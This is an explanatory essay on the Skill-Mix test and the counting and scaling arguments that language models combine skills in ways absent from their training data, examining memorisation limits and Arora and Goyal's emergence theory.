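# Does the number of possible skill combinations show that language models write text unlike anything in their training data?

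## The question and the test that raised it

Skill-Mix tests how well a language model can combine skills in a short piece of writing. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A skill here is anything nameable that a writer can do in a text, such as using a metaphor or arguing by modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; hence Q"). Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) proposed the test in *SKILL-MIX*, partly to compare models and partly to investigate the harder question of whether models write text unlike anything in their training data.

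In one example, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had to write three sentences about dueling that displayed self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics. It wrote a boast by a renowned duelist. The metaphor is "dance with steel", used for the fight, and the physics is in the claim that victory is "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". A statistical syllogism applies what is true of most cases to a particular one, and the duelist claims to be "inherently nimble, just like most others of my reputation". Self-serving bias means taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure, and the boast ends by blaming any possible defeat on "an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy". The answer was one sentence too long, which GPT-4 fixed when the researchers asked it to recheck.

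The prose is undistinguished, but it shows all four skills. However, people have written a great deal about duels, and some novelist or forum user may have already written a boast that combines the same four skills. How could anyone know that no such passage was in GPT-4's training data?

### Seen, memorised and reproduced

A training corpus is the collection of text from which a model learns, such as web pages, books, encyclopaedia articles and computer code. RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus behind one of Meta's early models, contains 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). OpenAI has not published GPT-4's corpus, so outside researchers cannot settle the question by searching it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding such details, and other developers are seldom more open. Yu and colleagues point out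 that this secrecy makes it hard to verify how original a model's output is. Even with access to the corpus, researchers could use a search engine to find a phrase, but a person or a model would have to read each passage to judge whether it contains a statistical syllogism.

A model has *seen* a passage if the passage was in its training corpus. It has *memorised* the passage if, after training, some prompt can make it output the wording exactly or nearly so. It *reproduces* the passage when it does this in an actual answer. A model must have seen a passage to memorise it, and must have memorised it to reproduce it from memory. But models memorise only part of what they train on, and a model that has memorised a passage may still write something else.

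If the training corpus contained no dueling passage of the right kind, GPT-4 did not copy one. But the presence of such a passage would not show whether GPT-4 copied it or composed its own boast without drawing on it.

Skill-Mix applies this reasoning to combinations of skills and topics, which are more abstract than wording. Each prompt specifies one *combination*, a set of k different skills together with one topic. A combination is *covered* if at least one training passage, a stretch of a few sentences, shows it, and *unseen* if none does. Every phrase in the dueling answer could be new and its combination still be covered, if another writer had joined the same four skills on the same topic in different words. The answer could also contain stock phrases ("dance with steel" sounds like one) even if its combination were unseen. When a combination is unseen, no single training passage does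 everything the prompt required.

### How the test works

The 2023 design used 101 skills and 100 topics. The researchers took most of the skills from textbooks on logic, rhetoric and theory of mind, and kept to skills with a Wikipedia entry or listing, so that any model's training data could be expected to include each skill on its own. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2024) explain in the conference version of *SKILL-MIX* that they left out skills so common that they might appear in a model's text by accident, and others that are hard to combine with other skills, such as situational irony. The topics, which include beekeeping, sewing, triathlons and the Ottoman Empire, are fairly rare. Each topic's name had to make up about one word in a million in Google's count of words in books. The group published only ten skills and ten topics, to stop developers from training models on the test.

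For each question the evaluator draws k skills and one topic at random. The number of possible skill subsets is "N choose k", the number of ways to pick k things from N when order does not matter. Take five skills (metaphor, red herring, modus ponens, spatial reasoning, self-serving bias) and subsets of two. There are five ways to pick the first skill and four ways to pick the second, which makes 20 ordered picks. But metaphor-then-red-herring is the same subset as red-herring-then-metaphor, so the 20 picks yield 10 subsets. In general, N choose k is

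N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1), divided by k × (k − 1) × … × 1.

With 101 skills, there are 5,050 possible pairs and 79,208,745 possible sets of five. Each set can be combined with any of the 100 topics, so a five-skill version of the test has about 7.9 billion possible prompts.

The prompt includes a definition and an example of every skill it names. The model writes a first answer and then gets one chance to improve it, this time in at most k − 1 sentences, so that it can't give each skill its own sentence. The task is slow for people. The researchers each tried six questions with k = 4 and took more than seven minutes per question on average.

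An answer can earn k + 3 points: one for each of the k skills, one for staying on topic, one for making sense and one for keeping to the length limit. A language model grades each answer three times, and the majority decides each point. The grader is usually GPT-4, even when GPT-4 also wrote the answer. The model being tested gets three attempts at each combination, and only the best one counts. The *success rate* is the share of combinations for which the best attempt earns full marks.

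Yu and colleagues tested ten models, most of them on 100 combinations at each value of k. The table gives their results for GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo. Under the stricter scoring, an answer gets no credit for a skill it mentions by name, and combinations containing any of the 17 most common skills are excluded.

| Skills (k) | GPT-4 | GPT-4, stricter scoring | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
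| 2 | .94 | .95 | .53 |
| 3 | .68 | .66 | .20 |
| 4 | .52 | .48 | .08 |
| 5 | .36 | .12 | .04 |
| 6 | .29 | .08 | not run |

GPT-4 stood well apart from the rest. Most of the other models were already failing almost every time at k = 3.

These figures count the best of three attempts, so the rate for a single attempt must be lower. By a rough calculation that is not from the paper, if the three attempts at a given combination succeed or fail independently, a best-of-three rate of .36 means that a single attempt earned full marks between 14% and 36% of the time. One good attempt is still enough to show that GPT-4 can produce a given combination.

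The stricter figures may also rest on few cases. Yu, Kaur and colleagues' reference code for *SKILL-MIX* (2023) has an option that excludes common skills by discarding combinations after the draw. If the published figures were produced this way, only about 39 of the 100 five-skill combinations would have remained, and .12 would represent four or five successes. The small sample matters because the group based its estimate of novelty on these stricter scores.

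Success rates on Skill-Mix depend partly on the grader, although the headline numbers come from GPT-4, which has usually been stricter than other model graders. With Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat as grader, GPT-4's success rate at k = 5 rose from .36 to .63, on a smaller sample of 30 combinations. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, had two models grade the three-skill answers of a small model that they had trained further for the task. GPT-4 gave full marks on 33% of combinations and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on 57%. Five researchers in language processing also marked five of GPT-4's answers by hand. On a typical point, GPT-4's mark differed from their average by 0.257, about as much as their own marks did (0.261). This is somewhat reassuring, but 35 points is a tiny sample and the humans did not agree very well.

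### Later models

The models listed in the reference code date from 2023, and the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 appear to have no published score on the original test. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, did use Skill-Mix, but to check a method of teaching new skills to a small model, Llama3.2-3B. They tested two skills at a time and used GPT-5 as the grader.

The nearest thing to an update of Skill-Mix is a different test, presented in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Sanjeev Arora, one of Skill-Mix's designers. It uses chains of two to ten questions in which each question calls for a different skill and depends on the previous answer. For example, the result of a calculation might be needed to plan a schedule. Average scores were 74.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 72.7% for GPT-5.5 and 70.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.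 All three scored four to six percentage points lower on a skill in a mixed chain than in a series of questions that used only that skill. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's .36 on Skill-Mix, because the newer test calls for skills one after another rather than in the same sentence, and it gives credit for each completed step, whereas a Skill-Mix answer that misses one point out of eight counts as a failure. Current models would probably beat GPT-4's 2023 scores on the original test, but this is a guess.

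The lack of newer scores does not weaken the argument much, because the argument requires only one model that succeeds on more combinations than its training data cover. The argument's proponents say that GPT-4 was already such a model.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the inference from counting to novelty runs as follows.

1. With N skills and T topics there are (N choose k) × T combinations, a number that grows very fast as k rises.
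2. Any one skill turns up in only a small share of passages, and so does any one topic. Skills also turn up independently, meaning that the presence of one in a passage does not change the chance of another. Every skill added to a combination therefore makes it many times rarer.
3. A training corpus contains a limited number of passages. Once k is large enough, the expected count of a combination (the average number of training passages that show it) falls well below one, and most combinations are unseen.
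4. The evaluator draws combinations at random, without regard to what the corpus contains, so most of the combinations in the test are unseen as well.
5. The model's success rate is higher than the share of combinations that the corpus covers. Some of its full-marks answers must then show unseen combinations.
6. A model cannot have memorised what it never saw. In those answers it put known skills together correctly in a way it had not met in training, which is called compositional generalisation, and so it is more than a "stochastic parrot", a 2021 phrase for a system that stitches together observed word forms without reference to meaning.

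Step 5 subtracts the number of combinations the corpus covers from the number the model gets right. Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus covered 10 of every 100 combinations and a model earned full marks on 36. Even if the model succeeded on all 10 covered combinations by copying, it would have had nothing to copy for its other 26 successes. Yu and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion, estimating that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers involved combinations absent from its training data.

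Some steps are more secure than others. Step 1 is arithmetic, and step 4 holds because of the way the test works. Step 2 is a claim about how people write, and it could be false, because a writer who has just committed one logical fallacy may well be more likely to commit another. Step 3 depends on facts about training corpora that nobody outside the companies can inspect, and any doubt about the grader also applies to step 5. Step 6 interprets what the numbers show about the model, so someone could accept all the numbers and still dispute it.

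In the talk *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora (2023) used the number of possible skill combinations as evidence that GPT-4 does more than repeat its training data. In a later talk, which Princeton University (2025) summarised, Arora still held that models learn to combine abstract skills in new ways. The opposing view is that new combinations prove little, because a system that only rearranged familiar forms of words, without understanding them, would also produce new combinations.

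## The view that counting forces novelty

The case for novelty compares the number of skill subsets with the number of passages in a training corpus. Arora and Goyal (2023) made this comparison in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, shortly before Skill-Mix appeared. They allow the list of skills to be almost as long as the corpus, so the training data probably includes every individual skill. But the number of subsets of k skills grows roughly as the number of skills to the power k, and soon far exceeds the size of the corpus. If a model "displays competency on even 10% of the k'-tuples of skills" (a k'-tuple is their term for a skill subset), it must have become competent at some subsets that were not in its training data.

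The argument works for any success rate above the corpus's coverage, not just 10%. It also does not require knowing how a model learns to combine skills. Arora and Goyal have a theory of that, based on random graphs, but someone could reject the theory and still accept the counting argument.

Arora and Goyal compare a language model's situation to the "poverty of the stimulus", the linguist Noam Chomsky's phrase for the idea that babies hear too little speech to learn a language from it. Chomsky concluded that people are born with a universal grammar. A language model starts from random numbers, so it has no inborn grammar to make up for what is missing from its data. Arora and Goyal also connect the count to AI safety. They use it to rebut the argument, sometimes made to play down the worry that models will behave in new ways, that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training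 corpus.

Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* brought the argument to a wider public in 2024. Sébastien Bubeck, who was then at Microsoft Research and had no part in the work, told the magazine that the models "cannot be just mimicking what has been seen in the training data". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called Skill-Mix "the most rigorous method I have seen" for showing that GPT-4 is more than a stochastic parrot. Arora said of GPT-4's answers, "Nobody has ever written this." Emily Bender, who co-wrote the stochastic parrot paper, declined to comment for lack of time.

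These claims differ in strength. Bubeck made a conditional argument that if a model can combine any four of a thousand skills, it must be generalising. Hinton said that the combinations "almost certainly did not occur in the training data", which is a claim about probability. Arora's remark is the strongest. It is probably true of the wording, but the same is true of most longer sentences that people write. A count can't show that it is true of the combination, because even if a corpus left 99% of combinations unseen, the dueling boast could still use one of the other 1%.

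### How many subsets there are

The table gives the number of subsets of Skill-Mix's 101 skills, with and without its 100 topics, and of a list of 1,000 skills.

| Skills (k) | Subsets of 101 skills | The same, with 100 topics | Subsets of 1,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 166,650 | 16.7 million | 166 million |
| 4 | 4,082,925 | 408 million | 41 billion |
| 5 | 79,208,745 | 7.9 billion | 8.3 trillion |
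| 6 | 1,267,339,920 | 127 billion | 1.4 quadrillion |

For four skills out of a thousand, Quanta Magazine gave the much larger figure of "1,000 to the fourth power", or a trillion. That is the number of ordered lists, including lists that repeat a skill. Four different skills can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, but the request to the model is the same in any order, so a trillion is about 24 times too high. The same method overstates the count by a factor of about 120 for five skills and about 720 for six.

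Yu and colleagues count subsets correctly in their paper. Arora spoke of "the number of skills to the power K" in the 2023 talk, which fairly describes how fast the number grows, though not its size.

The difference matters when the number of subsets is compared with the number of passages in the training data. Yu and colleagues counted the sentences in a sample of RedPajama, the open corpus, and estimated from it that the whole corpus has fewer than 50 billion. A short passage can begin at any sentence, so 50 billion is also a reasonable upper figure for the number of passages. A trillion subsets would outnumber the passages twenty to one, and at least some subsets would seem certain to be missing. But the correct figure of 41 billion subsets is smaller than the number of passages, so in the magazine's own example there is enough text for every subset to have its own passage.

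### What counting alone can guarantee

None of this shows that a corpus actually covers every subset. To find out what the count alone can prove, we can assume that the text is as unfavourable to the argument as possible. The calculation below is elementary and does not come from the published papers.

Take a passage that shows seven of the listed skills. It covers every set of five that someone could pick from those seven, and there are 21 of these. In general, a passage that shows m listed skills covers (m choose k) subsets of size k. If the corpus has L passages and none shows more than m listed skills, the whole corpus covers at most

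L × (m choose k)

different subsets. It reaches this limit only if no two passages ever cover the same subset. Whatever remains of the (N choose k) possible subsets must be unseen. This is a form of the pigeonhole principle: a clerk with fewer letters than pigeonholes has to leave some of them empty. The bound does not assume independence, or anything else about how people combine skills. It would hold even if every author in the corpus had conspired to cover as many subsets as possible.

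With 50 billion passages, a list of 1,000 skills and k = 5, the result depends heavily on m.

| Most listed skills in any passage (m) | Subsets covered per passage, at most | Share of all subsets covered, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 6 | 3.6% |
| 7 | 21 | 13% |
| 8 | 56 | 34% |
| 9 | 126 | 76% |
| 10 | 252 | no limit below 100% |

If no passage shows more than five or six of the skills, Arora and Goyal's inference holds, and a model that succeeds on 10% of subsets must have succeeded on some unseen ones. With a limit of seven skills per passage, a 10% success rate no longer proves this, and with a limit of ten, the corpus could in principle cover every subset. The inference can still hold if a few passages show many more skills. If one passage in a hundred showed twelve and the rest showed five, the corpus could cover only about 5% of the subsets.

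Arora and Goyal discuss a well-known test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader must resolve a pronoun, understand the causal "because", and know something about councilmen, permits and demonstrators. By their count, that is already five skills in one sentence, and three sentences like it could need fifteen. These skills are much finer-grained than those in Skill-Mix, which are mostly devices, such as modus ponens, that appear only occasionally in ordinary text. With a list of a thousand fine-grained skills, a passage that used ten of them would not be unusual.

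The argument is stronger for a longer list of skills. Arora and Goyal have in mind tens of thousands of elementary skills, and they note that scholars have named thousands. A list of 10,000 skills has about 416 trillion subsets of four. A model that succeeded on 10% of them would have gone beyond its training data unless some passages in that data showed 14 skills or more. With subsets of five, the same conclusion holds even if some passages show as many as 47 skills, and it is hard to see how three sentences could show more than that. For a list of this length, counting alone comes close to settling the question. But no one has measured a success rate on such a list, and Skill-Mix has only 101 skills.

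The count proves much less when applied to Skill-Mix's own list of skills, even if we include the 100 topics and generously assume that each passage is about only one. At k = 5, there are 7.9 billion combinations and 50 billion passages, or about six passages per combination, so counting doesn't guarantee that any combination is unseen. At k = 6, there are 127 billion combinations, and at least 61% of them must be unseen if no passage shows more than six listed skills. If passages can show seven, each one covers up to seven combinations and the guarantee disappears. It also disappears if the 17 most common skills are removed, as Yu and colleagues recommend, because the remaining 84 skills yield about 41 billion combinations of six skills and a topic, which is fewer than the number of passages.

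Even the 61% would not prove that GPT-4 wrote anything new. Up to 39% of combinations could still be covered, and GPT-4 earned full marks on only 29% at k = 6. Going by the count alone, all of its successes could have been among the covered combinations. A larger corpus would weaken the argument further because it could cover more combinations. In the talk, Arora assumed a training set of about 10 trillion, presumably tokens, for GPT-4. That is about eight times the size of RedPajama, with room for over 400 billion passages at the same sentence length.

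So the number of combinations alone doesn't establish novelty in the test that Yu and colleagues ran. A single passage covers at most about (m/N) to the power k of all the subsets, where m/N is the share of the listed skills that the passage shows. Adding skills to the list helps the argument only if this share falls. If a list ten times as long also meant ten times as many skills in each passage, there would be far more subsets, but each passage would cover at least as large a fraction of them as before. The argument therefore depends on the skills being rare. Applying it to GPT-4 requires an estimate of how often skills appear in real text, and also an assumption about how often they appear together, which the pigeonhole bound didn't need.

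### Whether a model could have stored the text

A separate argument is based on the model's size. Even if the corpus covered every combination, a model that answers from memory would have to store the passages in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Those parameters can hold only a limited amount of information.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by training small models on random data. Each training sequence was 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each token carries 11 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), so a sequence carries 704. The researchers calculated how many bits were needed to encode each sequence using the trained model, and counted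 the reduction from 704 bits as memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

They also mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or roughly one five-hundredth of a bit per training token. Storing ordinary text takes far fewer than 11 bits per token because much of it is predictable. A widely used formula for the accuracy of language models, which Arora and Goyal also use, implies that about 2.3 bits per token remain unpredictable even to an ideal model. By this rough estimate, the 8-billion-parameter model could store less than a tenth of 1% of its training text word for word.

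Estimates of capacity vary around the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, some of them widely. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 3.95 bits per parameter for full training of a small model, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at the same numerical precision. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same kind of test in a different set-up and finds only about 0.8. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates the capacity for factual knowledge at about 2 bits per parameter when the model sees each fact 1,000 times in training.

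Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that such studies underestimate capacity because they train models too briefly and tune the settings too little. They trained very small models on up to 49,920 random facts, for as many as 40,000 passes through the data. The number of facts a model could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width, which is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. But their headline comparison leaves out the table that holds one such list for every entity and relation, and in their experiments that table grows with the number of facts, so the result does not overturn the storage argument. However long a model is trained, a parameter stored as a 16-bit number also cannot hold more than 16 bits. Even at 16 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model would have room for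 less than half of 1% of its corpus.

The largest current models can store much more text. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold the unpredictable part of about 2.5 trillion tokens, which is 7 or 8% of its training corpus and twice the size of RedPajama. The real figure may be much lower, since DeepSeek stores most of the parameters as 4-bit numbers, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that compressing a trained model to 4 bits cut its capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. At that capacity, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could hold the unpredictable part of only about 1.5% of its corpus. No one outside OpenAI can make the same estimate for GPT-4, the model that took the test, because the company has not published its size.

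These limits rule out a model that stores its entire corpus and looks up a suitable passage for each prompt, but not one that stores only the passages the test calls for. One stored answer of 50 tokens for each of the 7.9 billion five-skill combinations would take up the capacity of roughly 255 billion parameters, about a sixth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total. But training would not favor those passages. Skill-Mix's list of skills was new and mostly secret when GPT-4 was tested, so nothing would have distinguished them from the billions of others. If a model stores a few per cent of its corpus without regard to the test, it will store only a few per cent of the useful passages.

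However, models memorise their training data very unevenly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel's first chapter, it produced nearly the whole book almost word for word. Researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some texts so thoroughly. A later note, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), describes the amount of copyrighted text that some models memorise as enormous "in raw, not relative, numbers", since even a tiny share of a huge corpus can be a lot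 of text.

Cooper also explains that the usual standard for evidence of memorisation is a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. GPT-4's dueling boast has 42 words, so a verbatim match in the training corpus would just meet that standard. A match on "dance with steel" alone would be very weak evidence.

The evidence suggests that language models don't copy ordinary text that appears only once in their training data. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on real web text with all duplicates removed. They could easily recover small datasets from the model. With large datasets, the model completed passages from its training data almost exactly as often as passages outside it, so its remaining successes came from generalization rather than memorization. But the models were small and the data unusually clean, whereas a real corpus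 may contain many copies of a popular book.

Whether a model has stored a passage is also a question about wording, while the dispute over Skill-Mix is about combinations of skills. A model may retain none of the wording of a passage about dueling and still have learned from it how to combine a boast with an excuse. Its answer would then not be a copy, but the combination would already have appeared in its training data.

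## A theory of why models would master combinations they never saw

The counting argument needs a model that succeeds on many skill subsets, and Arora and Goyal also give a reason to expect one. They start from the observation that larger models trained on more text predict text better, and work out what this implies about skills, given an assumption about how text is made. They don't analyse how training changes a model's parameters, which they consider too difficult.

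### Skills, passages and questions

Arora and Goyal picture language as a graph in which links join skills to passages. A link means that a reader needs the skill to understand the passage. The theory assumes that "Nature" produces each passage by drawing k skills independently at random and turning them into text. It doesn't require knowing what the skills are or how the text is made from them. k' is the size of the subset of skills whose mastery is in question, and it can't be larger than k.

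A second unknown process adds multiple-choice questions to the passages at test time. For the sentence about the councilmen who refused a permit, the question might be "Who feared violence?" A model's competence on a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly in passages that need that skill. Its competence on a subset of skills is the share it answers correctly in passages that need all of them.

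To connect these questions with training, the theory uses prediction loss, which is high when a model gave little probability to the words that came next. Some loss is unavoidable because a writer can continue a sentence in many ways. The rest is *excess loss*, which comes from the model's shortcomings. People are certain about who feared violence, so if a model gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability, all of its loss on that question is excess. The theory assumes that a model's average loss on the questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss on ordinary text.

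This is plausible as a tendency, since a model that misreads "they" will often predict the following words badly. But near-equality is a strong assumption, and Arora and Goyal acknowledge that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat on language tasks. They prove that every point in a text has a two-way question with a limited error rate, but the question is which of two lists contains the next word, and they call such questions "fairly artificial". They also allow the question-writing process to tailor questions to each model, which makes the assumption easier to satisfy but the questions less like an ordinary exam.

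### The main theorem

Suppose a model fails on a share θ of all passages. These failures could be concentrated on a few skills, so a model that fails on 10% of passages might still fail on nearly every passage that needs modus ponens. The main theorem limits this concentration. In its simplest version all skills are equally common, and there are far more passages than skills. Then at least a share 1 − α of the skills have no more than a share βθ of their passages among the failures, for any α and β (with β above 1 and αβ below 1) that satisfy

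H(θ) + kθ × [H(αβ) − αβ log(1/α) − (1 − αβ) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0,

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x), with logarithms to base 2.

The first term of the inequality, H(θ), measures how many different sets of failed passages there could be. The second term measures how unlikely it is that one particular set sends β times the expected share of its links to one particular group of skills. If that group makes up a share α of the list, each link has a chance α of leading to it, so a huge number of random draws would have to be skewed toward the group. If the sum of the two terms is negative, the improbability outweighs the number of sets, and almost certainly no set of failures is that concentrated.

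The theorem has to cover every possible set of failures because the model has trained on text from the same graph, so which passages it fails on depends on the graph's links in a way nobody can predict. The failures can't be treated as a random sample. Arora and Goyal assume only a limit on how many passages the model fails on, and their result holds even if the failures fall in the worst possible places.

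Solving the inequality for 80% of the skills gives the following limits. The limit in the last row holds even without a random graph. If a model failed more than half the time on more than a fifth of the skills, those failures alone would make up more than a tenth of all the links, which is impossible for a model that fails on 10% of passages.

| Skills per passage (k) | Highest failure rate for 80% of skills, if the model fails on 10% of passages | The same, if it fails on 5% |
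|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 21% |
| 8 | 31% | 16% |
| 16 | 24% | 13% |
| Plain counting | 50% | 25% |

The theorem's improvement over plain counting is not enormous, but it grows with the number of skills in each passage. With only two skills per passage, the theorem adds nothing at these failure rates. Arora and Goyal therefore predict that models learn skills more effectively from more complex text, such as a college textbook, than from simple text at the same loss.

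### From single skills to sets of eight

The next result is about scale. If a model's excess loss falls by a factor of k', the theory gives it the same guarantee on subsets of k' skills as it previously had on single skills. Arora and Goyal combine this with a published formula for prediction loss:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.61 is the unavoidable part and the other two terms are the excess. Making both N and D ten times larger cuts the excess roughly in half. So after one tenfold scale-up the model should be as good at pairs of skills as it was at single skills, after two it should be as good at sets of four, and after three at sets of eight. Each step is expensive, since a tenfold increase in both parameters and data takes about a hundred times as much computation.

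In the paper's example, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens, three tenfold steps up, should then be good at most sets of eight. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such sets. By the pigeonhole bound, the corpus could cover less than 0.1% of these sets, even if a passage began at every token and each passage used 100 skills.

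The paper's own check is looser. It compares 10^10 × 10^8 with 10^32. The first figure overstates the size of the larger corpus by a factor of 100,000, and the second counts ordered lists instead of subsets. Neither error changes the conclusion that most of these sets are missing from the corpus, but the model's competence with them is doubtful.

### Whether the skills are really combined

To extend the result from single skills to subsets, the proof joins k' randomly chosen passages end to end. Each joined text involves k' × k skills, which the proof treats as k random subsets of k' skills each. The proof keeps all the original questions and adds no new ones. It then applies the main theorem to the joined texts, with subsets in place of single skills.

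Suppose a model fails on 8% of passages, and scaling up reduces this to 1%. If it reads eight unrelated passages in a row, it will fail on at least one no more than 8% of the time. This is essentially the whole gain. If one passage needs an understanding of metaphor and the next needs modus ponens, the model gets credit for the pair without facing a question that needs both. So the proof shows that a model can handle several passages correctly in a row, but not that it can combine the skills in a single passage, which Skill-Mix requires when it gives the model fewer sentences than skills.

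People can easily lose this distinction when they restate the result. In Berthon and colleagues' description, for example, a tenfold increase in parameters makes a model as competent on sets of 2k skills as it was on sets of k. They define each set as the skills that a single piece of text requires.

Arora and Goyal also consider a version without the joining, which splits the k skills of one passage into k/k' subsets and applies the theorem to those. They describe the resulting estimate as weak and often trivial. With 16 skills per passage, the limits for sets of four would be those in the first row of the table, and the limits for sets of eight would be no better than those from plain counting.

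But a simple counting argument, which is not in the paper, still supports part of the result. If nature draws skills at random with equal chances, then in the long run every subset of k' skills, with k' no larger than k, appears in the same number of passages. The model's average failure rate over all subsets then equals its failure rate on passages. If it fails on 5% of passages, at least 80% of the subsets must have failure rates of 25% or less. These are subsets of skills within single passages, and the argument doesn't require joined texts or a doubling rule.

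The shortcut also shows that the novelty comes mostly from the assumption that each passage draws its skills at random. If every passage is a random draw from a list of thousands of skills, almost every new passage needs a large set of skills that never appeared together in the training corpus, so a model that predicts new text well must be coping with unseen combinations all the time. But if writers mostly return to familiar combinations, a model could reach the same low loss while failing on nearly every unfamiliar one. Arora and Goyal don't derive the assumption of random draws from anything more basic.

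Arora and Goyal slightly relax the assumption that skills are drawn at random. They suggest that real text may contain several clusters, such as everyday writing, finance and science, with random draws inside each cluster. The theorem then applies to each cluster separately, so it guarantees nothing about a subset whose skills never occur in the same cluster. A sceptic would most want to test those subsets. Arora and Goyal leave finer structure to future work.

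The size of the test is also idealised, because the proof requires the joined texts to far outnumber the subsets of skills. For sets of eight skills from a list of 10,000, this means well over 10^27 texts, vastly more than people have ever written. The guarantee therefore applies to an imaginary, practically endless supply of text that follows the same statistical pattern as the training data.

### From comprehension to Skill-Mix

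Even if its assumptions hold, the theory implies competence only on text from the same distribution as the training corpus. Arora and Goyal say that a model may fail to learn many skills and combinations, and may misapply some that it has learned. When some skills are more common than others, the theorem also weights them by how often they occur, so a guarantee for 80% of skills by weight could leave out a very large number of rare ones. Skill-Mix avoids common skills by design, so the theorem might guarantee little about the skills that Skill-Mix tests.

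The theory is also about reading, whereas Skill-Mix tests writing. A student may recognise a statistical syllogism in a multiple-choice exam but be unable to use one in a boast about dueling. The reverse is also possible, because multiple-choice questions test some skills poorly. Arora and Goyal note that irony is hard to test this way, since one of the options has to explain the joke. In an appendix, they asked a chatbot to write a couple of lines showing four skills, including a simple understanding of physics. It wrote about a man named John watching a sunset and gave the setting sun as its example of physics. They presented this as an illustration and left a thorough evaluation for later.

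In the 2023 talk, Arora presented Skill-Mix as an experiment that came out of the theory. *Emergence of unexpected complex skills in LLMs* (2024), the abstract of a later talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, goes further and says that experiments based on Skill-Mix "verify this prediction", including the prediction about combinations never seen in training. This seems too strong. Larger models generally combined more skills, as the theory predicts, but the doubling rule can't be checked against GPT-4, whose size is secret, and the claim that its combinations were unseen depends on a separate estimate. Arora and Goyal do not appear to have published a version of the doubling result for skills within one passage, or a defence of random draws.

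### Later theories

Researchers have since replaced several parts of the theory. Most of this work still begins with a graph of skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that theories in this area leave open what the building blocks are and how they combine in practice.

Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, added an explicit learning process. Their simplest learner acquires a new skill from a passage only if it already knows every other skill there. Each skill it learns leaves fewer unknown skills in other passages, so learning can suddenly cascade. The cascade begins at about one training passage per skill when passages average three skills, and at about 2.5 when they average five. This explains how a learner might acquire individual skills from text that always mixes them, but it can't explain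 how the learner combines them, because Liao and colleagues define a passage as understood once the learner knows each of its skills. They also still assume that skills are drawn independently and with equal probability.

In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) derived one of the empirical scaling rules that earlier theories had assumed, namely that model size and training data should grow in proportion. They also proposed that if skills A and B appear together often enough in the training data, and so do B and C, then the model can combine A with C. Under this rule, a model can use a set of skills together if a chain of such links connects every pair in the set.

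This rule would let relatively few links connect many skills. By a standard result about random graphs, a large connected group begins to form among 1,000 skills once about 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs are linked. The ability to combine skills would then appear suddenly, whereas in Arora and Goyal's theory it improves gradually. But Nayak and Varshney assert the rule without proving it. Even if a corpus often joins metaphor with self-serving bias, and self-serving bias with statistical syllogism, a model trained on it might not be able to fit a metaphor into a statistical syllogism. Someone who doubts that models generalise would reject the rule for that reason. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) extends the same picture to reasoning while a model is in use, again with links that form independently.

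Some experimental evidence supports sudden thresholds. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) reports on small models trained on an artificial language to learn which properties can go with which things. Its theory predicts that the threshold for learning this grows as the square root of the product of the number of things and the number of properties.

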